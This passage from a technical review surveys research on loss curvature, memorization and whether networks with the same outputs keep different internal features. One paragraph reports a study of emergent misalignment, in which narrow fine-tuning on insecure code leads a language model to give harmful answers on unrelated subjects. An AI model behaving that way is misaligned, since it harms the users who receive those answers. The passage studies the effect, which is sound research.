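| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model to reach 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. General damage doesn't explain such errors. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit, yet it kept 90% of the original score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while the K-FAC edit kept 66%. The worst result, which the ranges in the table leave out, was on a separate test of multistep arithmetic, where accuracy fell from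 29.2% to 11.6%, or 40% of the original.

Common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities changed by a few percentage points, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. This pattern is expected because curvature is averaged over examples, so a direction that few examples use has low average curvature even if those examples depend on it completely.

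The low-curvature directions in this model therefore stored content that was rarely used, though some of it was useful. By the description-length argument, a flat weight needs few bits, but many flat weights together can still store a lot of information.

The cause of the arithmetic errors is still unknown. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized small sums, or that it may calculate with precise, specialized machinery that few training examples use. Either would produce low average curvature.

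### Memorized labels in a vision transformer

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because experimenters can choose what the network must memorize. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the images. They then edited the feed-forward layers in the first and last blocks.

| | Original network | K-FAC edit | Singular-value truncation |
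|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their random label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

After the edit, the network correctly classified two thirds of the images it had learned to misclassify. It had received no new training, so the remaining weights must already have been able to compute the features of the true class. Memorizing the wrong labels had changed the network's answers without making it discard those features, although the original answers alone would have suggested that it had.

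Before any edit, the researchers also compared how strongly memorized and ordinary images activated the different weight directions. At the last layer, the tenth of directions with the highest curvature responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to memorized ones. Stronger weight decay during training typically sharpened the separation between the two kinds of image.

### How much of the effect comes from curvature

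Singular-value truncation seriously challenges the curvature explanation. It uses neither activations nor gradients, yet it did about as well as K-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model. The K-FAC edit had a clearer advantage in the vision transformer and on the quotations in the 1-billion-parameter model, which reproduced 27.7% of them after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after truncation.

The two methods may remove similar components. A trained matrix may respond most strongly to the directions in which its inputs are largest, and those directions also have high curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggested this but did not test it directly. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads in Pythia and GPT-2 models also suppresses verbatim memorization. Recitation may simply be fragile enough that many ways of removing lightly used parts of a model disrupt it.

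The choice of layers also matters. Merullo and colleagues searched over sets of up to three layers and used known memorized passages to choose among them. Their results show that low-curvature components in the chosen layers support recitation, but they don't establish that low curvature identifies memorized content throughout the model.

K-FAC also combines two reasons why a weight direction may be flat, a weak response in later layers and little variation in the incoming activations. Memorized passages are unusual, so they may produce unusual activations, and the eigenvalues of A alone might be enough to find them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the comparison of memorized and ordinary text used only the eigenvectors of A, ordered by the curvature estimate. At one layer, the flattest half of these directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text, and the steepest tenth responded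 26% more strongly to ordinary text. An edit based on A alone would help to tell the two reasons apart.

*CurvDelta* (2026) confines new learning and the deliberate removal of knowledge to the same flat directions, specifically those that are flat for both K-FAC factors. If no permitted direction has a curvature above κ, a weight change ΔW raises the estimated loss on the behaviour to be preserved by at most ½κ‖ΔW‖². For example, if κ = 0.001 and ‖ΔW‖² = 100, the limit is 0.05. But this limit applies to an average over the chosen data, so an ability that appears rarely in those data could still get much worse, as arithmetic did in OLMo-2.

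### Tests with the exact Fisher matrix

K-FAC's approximations can't explain every result, because a smaller study found a similar separation without them. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. They calculated the exact Fisher matrix for each layer, then kept only the steepest directions of one layer at a time.

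In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on ordinary images, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers restored more directions. So even when the curvature is exact, the separation between ordinary and noise images depends on the layer.

How well curvature separates correct labels from memorized wrong ones also depends on which data the Fisher matrix averages over. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the ordinary training images wrong labels. In a late convolutional layer, the steep directions favoured the correct labels when they calculated the matrix from correctly labelled images only. This preference weakened when they included the mislabelled images, and it no longer held when they edited all layers together. The cleanest separation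 therefore required knowing in advance which examples the network had memorized.

To see which examples contribute to a direction, Bernstein and colleagues used the participation ratio,

(Σcᵢ)² / (n Σcᵢ²)

where cᵢ is the curvature on example i and n is the number of examples. In the three-example table above, this ratio is 1 for the shared direction and 1/3 for each private one. In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, it fell about tenfold from the steepest directions to the flattest. Ordinary images dominated the steep directions, and noise images dominated the flat ones. With wrong labels, however, correctly and incorrectly labelled images contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum.

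Memorized examples don't always have separate weight directions. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine steepest directions of one noise image's Fisher matrix, accuracy across the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, so these images evidently shared some of the weights that stored them. When they did the same for one mislabelled image, the model still gave the memorized wrong label for 99.8% of the mislabelled images.

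Small transformers trained for a long time to infer linear rules from examples in the prompt, using a limited set of rules, memorized those rules and became worse at new ones. Keeping only the high-curvature weight directions of one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. The same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse.

A linear model explains when such an edit helps. Its inputs are r informative features and d random "barcode" features of variance 1, which have no relation to the true target. With n noisy training examples, the regression fits part of the label noise through chance correlations with the barcode. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error by

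(variance of the label noise) × d/(n − r − d − 1)

With r = 10, d = 100 and n = 410, this is about a third of the noise variance. But in linear regression, curvature is the variance of the input, so an informative feature can also be flat. Bernstein and colleagues show that informative features with variance below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.5 here, become mixed with the barcode. Removing the flat directions then also removes useful information, and keeping all directions works better when few labels are wrong.

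### When high curvature marks shared structure

High curvature on individual examples is an unreliable sign of memorization. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured curvature with respect to the input image in image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Average curvature over the training images rose as the models began to copy them, and it diverged from the average over held-out images at about the time copying accelerated. But once copying was common, an image's curvature didn't predict how often the model reproduced it.

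*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) gives one reason why such predictions can fail. Parts of an image can have high curvature because their content is simple and varies little in the data. Subtracting the curvature measured without a prompt or other condition locates memorized regions better. These two studies concern curvature in images, so they don't test the claim about weights.

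Emergent misalignment occurs when training a language model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation predicts that the loss is flat along the weight directions that carry this change, so the weights can drift along them freely. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) built an eight-dimensional set of weight directions from the updates of three misaligned versions of a 14-billion-parameter model and measured how the loss rose along them.

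The loss rose almost exactly quadratically with distance (the exponent was 2.001), so there was no sign of degeneracy. The total curvature was 6.92 times that of eight random directions. This fits the idea that structure used across many subjects has high average curvature. However, Papyan, reviewing earlier work, mentions that training gradients tend to lie in the steepest directions, so weight updates may be steeper than random directions regardless of what the model learns from them. A comparison with the updates from harmless fine-tuning would be more informative.

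The curvature result concerns the weight directions, not the "persona subspace" in the title of Nadaf's paper. Nadaf extracted that subspace from the model's activations before the harmful training. Removing it from the activations during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The evidence comes from one researcher and one model.

### Looking for features in the loss landscape

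These studies all start with a known behaviour and examine where it lies in the curvature spectrum. A more ambitious project used the loss landscape to find the features themselves. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that because training lowers the loss, the loss landscape must determine which features a network learns. This argument leaves out the starting weights, which can also change the representation.

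In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a method with two main steps. The first finds the principal components of a layer's activations, drops those with almost no variance and rescales the rest to variance 1. The second calculates how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer, drops those with no effect and orders the rest by the size of their effect. These steps correspond to the two reasons a weight direction can be flat.

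Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ with variance 9 and h₂ with variance 1, and the next layer uses only h₂. Principal component analysis ranks h₁ first, while the local interaction basis removes it. A probe could still read h₁ perfectly, so the local interaction basis identifies what later layers use but can miss other information the layer keeps.

The method worked fairly well on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 irrelevant directions among the networks' principal components and three in the new basis. But the new directions were not consistently easier to interpret.

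In a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the method found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal component analysis spread this distinction over several directions. The last layer's direction alone scored 0.932 and the whole network scored 0.946, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Setting the value along the direction to the average for an image's true category raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Because this gives the network part of the answer, the increase mainly confirms that the output depends on the direction.

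The results on language models were weak. In GPT2-small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning, and ordinary principal components were about as interpretable. The researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions between directions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis had a more consistent advantage over principal components in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, but its directions were no easier to interpret.

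In the discussion below Apollo Research's post, one respondent's best guess was that the local interaction basis failed because of superposition, since the basis can't contain more directions than the layer has dimensions. Another suggestion was that local gradients miss connections through saturated attention, where small changes have no effect. The respondent doubted this because averaging gradients along a whole path of activations had given similar results.

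## Can networks with the same outputs keep different features?

Two networks can give the same output for every input while keeping different features, so the loss alone doesn't determine what a network keeps. One spare hidden unit is enough to build such a pair, as in the description-length example.

Suppose a network has to output x₁, and its input also contains an unneeded feature x₂. The two are independent and have variance 1. One hidden unit carries x₁, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. The other computes cx₂, where c is its gain, and the output reads this unit with a readout weight r. The network's output is

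x₁ + rcx₂

and its average loss is ½r²c² times the variance of x₂. At r = 0 the network fits exactly, whatever c is. The curvature along c is then zero, and the curvature along r is c² times the variance of x₂.

| Gain c | Output | Can a probe recover x₂? | x₂'s share of hidden variance | Curvature along the readout weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | No | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | x₁ | Yes | 50% | 1 |
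| 3 | x₁ | Yes | 90% | 9 |

At c = 3, the direction of highest curvature in the network is associated with x₂, the feature that doesn't affect the output. The largest curvature among the weights that carry x₁ is only 2. The curvature along r measures how much the loss would rise if the output started to depend on x₂, so high curvature here marks a feature that the network keeps but doesn't use.

All three networks minimize the loss. At r = 0 the slope of the loss is zero along both c and r, so gradient descent leaves c unchanged. A preference for flat minima or small weights favours the network with c = 0, because the sharpness and the sum of squared weights both include a c² term. As with irrelevant inputs in the earlier linear networks, a weight penalty shrinks c exponentially but never to zero, so a probe could still read x₂ if there were no noise.

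### What fixes the representation in linear networks

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every best fit of a two-layer linear network W₂W₁x whose hidden layer is not a bottleneck. In each best fit, the hidden layer has to keep the input directions that help predict the target, so those directions stay decodable. The hidden layer can stretch and mix them almost freely, and it can also include directions that don't help.

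An unneeded direction can share a unit with a useful one. For example, if h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, the output h₁ − h₂ equals x₁. Changing x₂ in the input doesn't affect the output because x₂ cancels, but changing h₂ alone does.

Braun and colleagues divide the best fits into four nested or overlapping classes by what else they minimize. All sizes are sums of squares.

| Class | Also minimizes | Hidden representation |
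|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |

In one general solution, the hidden activations for a set of items form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points. This solution was chosen to show how much the hidden activations can vary while the network still gives the correct outputs.

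Networks with minimum weight norm and networks with minimum representation norm both drop the unneeded directions, but they can give the useful ones different shares of the hidden variance. For example, when a network copies two independent inputs with variances 4 and 1, the inputs account for 80% and 20% of the hidden variance under minimum weight norm, and 67% and 33% under minimum representation norm. The two classes coincide when the inputs are whitened.

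Braun and colleagues then ask what could push a network into a class with a fixed representation. Accuracy on new data can't do it, because the output depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to input noise can't either. Noise of variance σ² on every input raises the expected loss by ½σ² times the size of W₂W₁, which says nothing about the hidden layer. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise in each layer and P training examples, it raises the expected loss by

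(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²) / 2P

plus a constant, where X holds the training inputs and W₁X the hidden activations. Only the solutions with minimum representation norm minimize this.

The result is closely tied to flatness. Expanding the product shows that adding independent noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the expected loss by ½σ² times the sharpness, plus a constant. In these networks, therefore, the flattest solutions contain no unneeded features. A solution that is only fairly flat can still represent one weakly, as in the example of the spare unit with a small gain.

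Similar tests on ReLU networks gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They then added hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, as in the example above. The outputs stayed exactly the same, but the test error of the enlarged networks rose faster than that of the originals when noise was added to the weights. Duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights did less harm, because the noise partly averaged out. In another network, Braun and colleagues reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image.

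Their analysis establishes which solutions exist, and leaves open which of them training finds.

### Following flat directions away from a trained network

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, use curvature to search for alternatives to a trained network. They replace the training loss with a function-matching loss,

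½ × average of ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀ is the original network, f is the altered one, and the average runs over a fixed set of inputs. This loss needs no labels. It is zero at the original weights, where its slope is also zero and its Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton part exactly.

The method repeatedly takes a small step along directions in which the function-matching loss is nearly flat, then takes a few steps of gradient descent on that loss to correct any drift in the outputs. If the loss is still above a ceiling, the method rejects the step, shortens the next one and recomputes the flat directions.

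The search can also pursue a goal, such as making the activations as different as possible from the original ones. It then follows the gradient of that goal, after multiplying the part along each eigenvector by

1 / (1 + λ/μ)

where λ is the curvature and μ a threshold. With μ = 0.001, a direction with curvature 0.00001 keeps 99% of its part of the gradient, and one with curvature 1 keeps 0.1%.

Holding the outputs fixed is a much tighter constraint than holding the loss fixed. Huang and colleagues compared the two on a vision transformer, using 512 images and 1,000 classes. Matching all the logits imposes 512,000 conditions, and after a large change in the activations the network still made the same prediction on 99.3% of the images. Fixing only the average cross-entropy imposes one condition, and after an equally large change 79.3% of the predictions stayed the same, because a higher loss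 on some images could be offset by a lower loss on others.

### How far the representations moved

Huang and colleagues mostly measured change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in two representations and equals 1 if the patterns match up to scale. CKA can be low even if no feature has disappeared. In the opening example, the networks with c = 0.1 and c = 3 both keep x₂, but their CKA is 0.12. This is close to the CKA of 0.11 between the networks with c = 0 and c = 3, where the c = 0 network doesn't keep x₂.

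The smallest networks in the study were recurrent, with 64 hidden units and 4,611 weights. The task was to remember the last nonzero signal on each of three channels, which makes eight possible memory states. The original networks stored these as eight fixed points, hidden states that don't change when there is no input. An undirected walk along flat directions removed the fixed points, while accuracy stayed above 99.9%. The hidden state then kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that don't affect the output.

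The larger test started from a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained on ImageNet. The search held the network's outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places and tried to lower the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original. The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm. By CKA, the new network resembled the original less than seven other trained models and a transformer with random weights did. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which the search had not used, fell by less than 1%.

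Damage to the network doesn't explain the change. When Huang and colleagues added random noise to the weights until accuracy had fallen by the same amount, CKA stayed above 0.98. They also looked at the five pairs of photographs that each network represented as most similar. Both networks' pairs had similar content and colours. The original network's pairs also had similar spatial layouts, but the altered network's pairs were only about as similar in layout as random pairs.

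These measurements concern geometry, so they don't show whether any feature stopped being decodable. Huang and colleagues came closer to a probe with a regression that used a model's activations to predict recorded responses to images in the visual cortex of macaques. They steered a larger vision transformer toward higher or lower prediction scores while nearly preserving its outputs. Its scores ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a wider range than the roughly 0.074 spanned by seven different architectures. On images and recording sites not used for the steering, the transformer's range shrank to 0.039. The regression used only 25 components, so its scores may also reflect changes in how much variance each feature had.

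### Outside the inputs that were held fixed

Networks whose outputs match on a finite set of inputs may still differ on other inputs. Huang and colleagues tested the altered transformers on ordinary ImageNet images, a newer collection of similar images, artistic renditions and sketches. The networks steered by CKA agreed with the original less often on renditions and sketches than on photographs. In most cases, though, they agreed with it at least as often as networks whose last stage of training had been repeated with a different random seed.

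Another set of walks targeted neighbour overlap, the share of each image's ten nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. These walks preserved the function less well. Agreement with the original predictions was about 85% on ImageNet and 60% on sketches, lower than it was for networks with a different seed.

The recurrent networks also behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. As signals weakened, some of the altered networks made errors before the original did, while strong signals disrupted only the network from the undirected walk. One network steered towards different dynamics lost its memories sooner when signals were rare. So these networks compute nearly the same function on familiar inputs and somewhat different functions on other inputs. Only constructions like the spare hidden unit give identical outputs on every input.

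In reinforcement learning, the search was designed to change the actions while preserving estimated reward, so those networks did not have the same outputs. One simulated fly learned to follow an odour along the edge of its plume instead of through the middle. It found the source in some episodes with sparse odour, where the original fly had always failed.

### Activation directions that the output ignores

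A flat weight direction changes the activations for many inputs at once. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, instead keep the weights fixed and change the activations for one text at a time. They treat the loss on the next token as a function of the hidden state at some layer, with all later layers left as they are. Near a good prediction, its curvature is approximately

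K = JᵀFJ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the hidden state, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. This is the activation curvature from the first section, where F is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.

When there are two possible tokens, widening the gap between their logits by a small amount δ raises the expected loss by about ½ × 0.25 × δ² if each token has probability 0.5, but only about ½ × 0.01 × δ² if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. A change along the same hidden direction can therefore affect the loss much more in one context than in another.

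Mudarisov and colleagues applied this to ten language models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. At each layer, they treated the top eigenvectors of K as the output-sensitive directions and the rest as approximately null. They moved the hidden state by the same distance in each set of directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Moves in the sensitive directions changed the probabilities by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer, and the gap typically widened towards the output. The effective number of sensitive directions grew with depth but stayed far below the width of the layer.

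Some gap was inevitable because the method selects the sensitive directions by their curvature. A stricter test is whether the quadratic formula predicts the size of the change. Along the steepest directions, the formula ranked the changes most accurately for the smallest moves and generally less accurately as the moves grew. Along random directions, very small moves produced changes too small to measure reliably, but the formula worked well for moderate moves.

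The formula, which uses only the curvature, also describes changes in the model's predictions much better than changes in its training loss. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the actual next token, which usually has a nonzero slope at the current hidden state. For small moves, this slope accounted for most of the change in loss.

A probe may still read a feature along a null direction. The feature may also affect the prediction of later words, because K concerns the prediction at only one position. The image details that Fedzechkina and colleagues recovered near the output could lie in such directions.

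### Why separately trained networks still resemble each other

Although very different representations can produce the same outputs, networks trained from different starting weights often develop similar features, as *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, objective or type of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to.

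How much networks converge depends on the measure of similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues for a narrower version of the hypothesis. Researchers often report the highest similarity between any layer of one network and any layer of another. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so larger networks have more chances of a high score. Shuffling the inputs of one network shows how high the scores get by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for this largely removed the rise of CKA with model size, but the rise in neighbour overlap remained. The representations of larger models were more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

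Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. They find that applying the correction to a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question. They also consider neighbour overlap a weak criterion, far short of the agreement the original hypothesis claims.

Even strong convergence wouldn't show that the task requires one representation. Huang and colleagues steered a small vision transformer towards a larger one, raising the average similarity (CKA) between matching depths from 0.78 to 0.96. The small model kept 96% of its predictions on the images used as a constraint and about 90% on other images. They could also move its representation far from where it started. The small model's outputs were compatible with a wide range of similarity values, and training had produced just one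 of them.

In convolutional networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues found that wider networks had a larger fraction of flat directions, and that adding classes reduced that fraction. Harder tasks therefore constrain networks more, as defenders of the Platonic hypothesis would expect. But larger networks have more freedom on the same task, so if they resemble each other more, something other than the task's constraints must explain it.

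Huang and colleagues suggest that training samples only a narrow subset of the possible solutions. They have weaker evidence about how rare the other solutions are, because a steered search can find even very rare networks. In the recurrent networks, undirected walks reached representations about as different from the original as those of separately trained networks, and only steered walks went much further. Similar representations might therefore be common because most nearby solutions have them. The loss landscape would then partly explain why networks converge on similar representations, even though they don't need to do so to reach the minimum loss.

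Braun and colleagues offer another explanation, that training favours solutions that tolerate noise in the weights or have small norms. An explicit weight penalty makes this preference part of the objective, and in their linear networks it fixes the representation up to rotation. Without a penalty, the preference has to come from the starting weights or the training algorithm.

Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary stochastic gradient descent from their altered recurrent networks for 8,000 steps. The networks settled near their altered representations and did not return to the original one. This suggests that, at least in these small networks, gradient descent doesn't quickly erase an unusual representation once it exists. The similarity between normal training runs therefore probably depends more on where they start and the path they take. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the training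 procedure and the objective determine which kinds of similarity appear reliably across runs.
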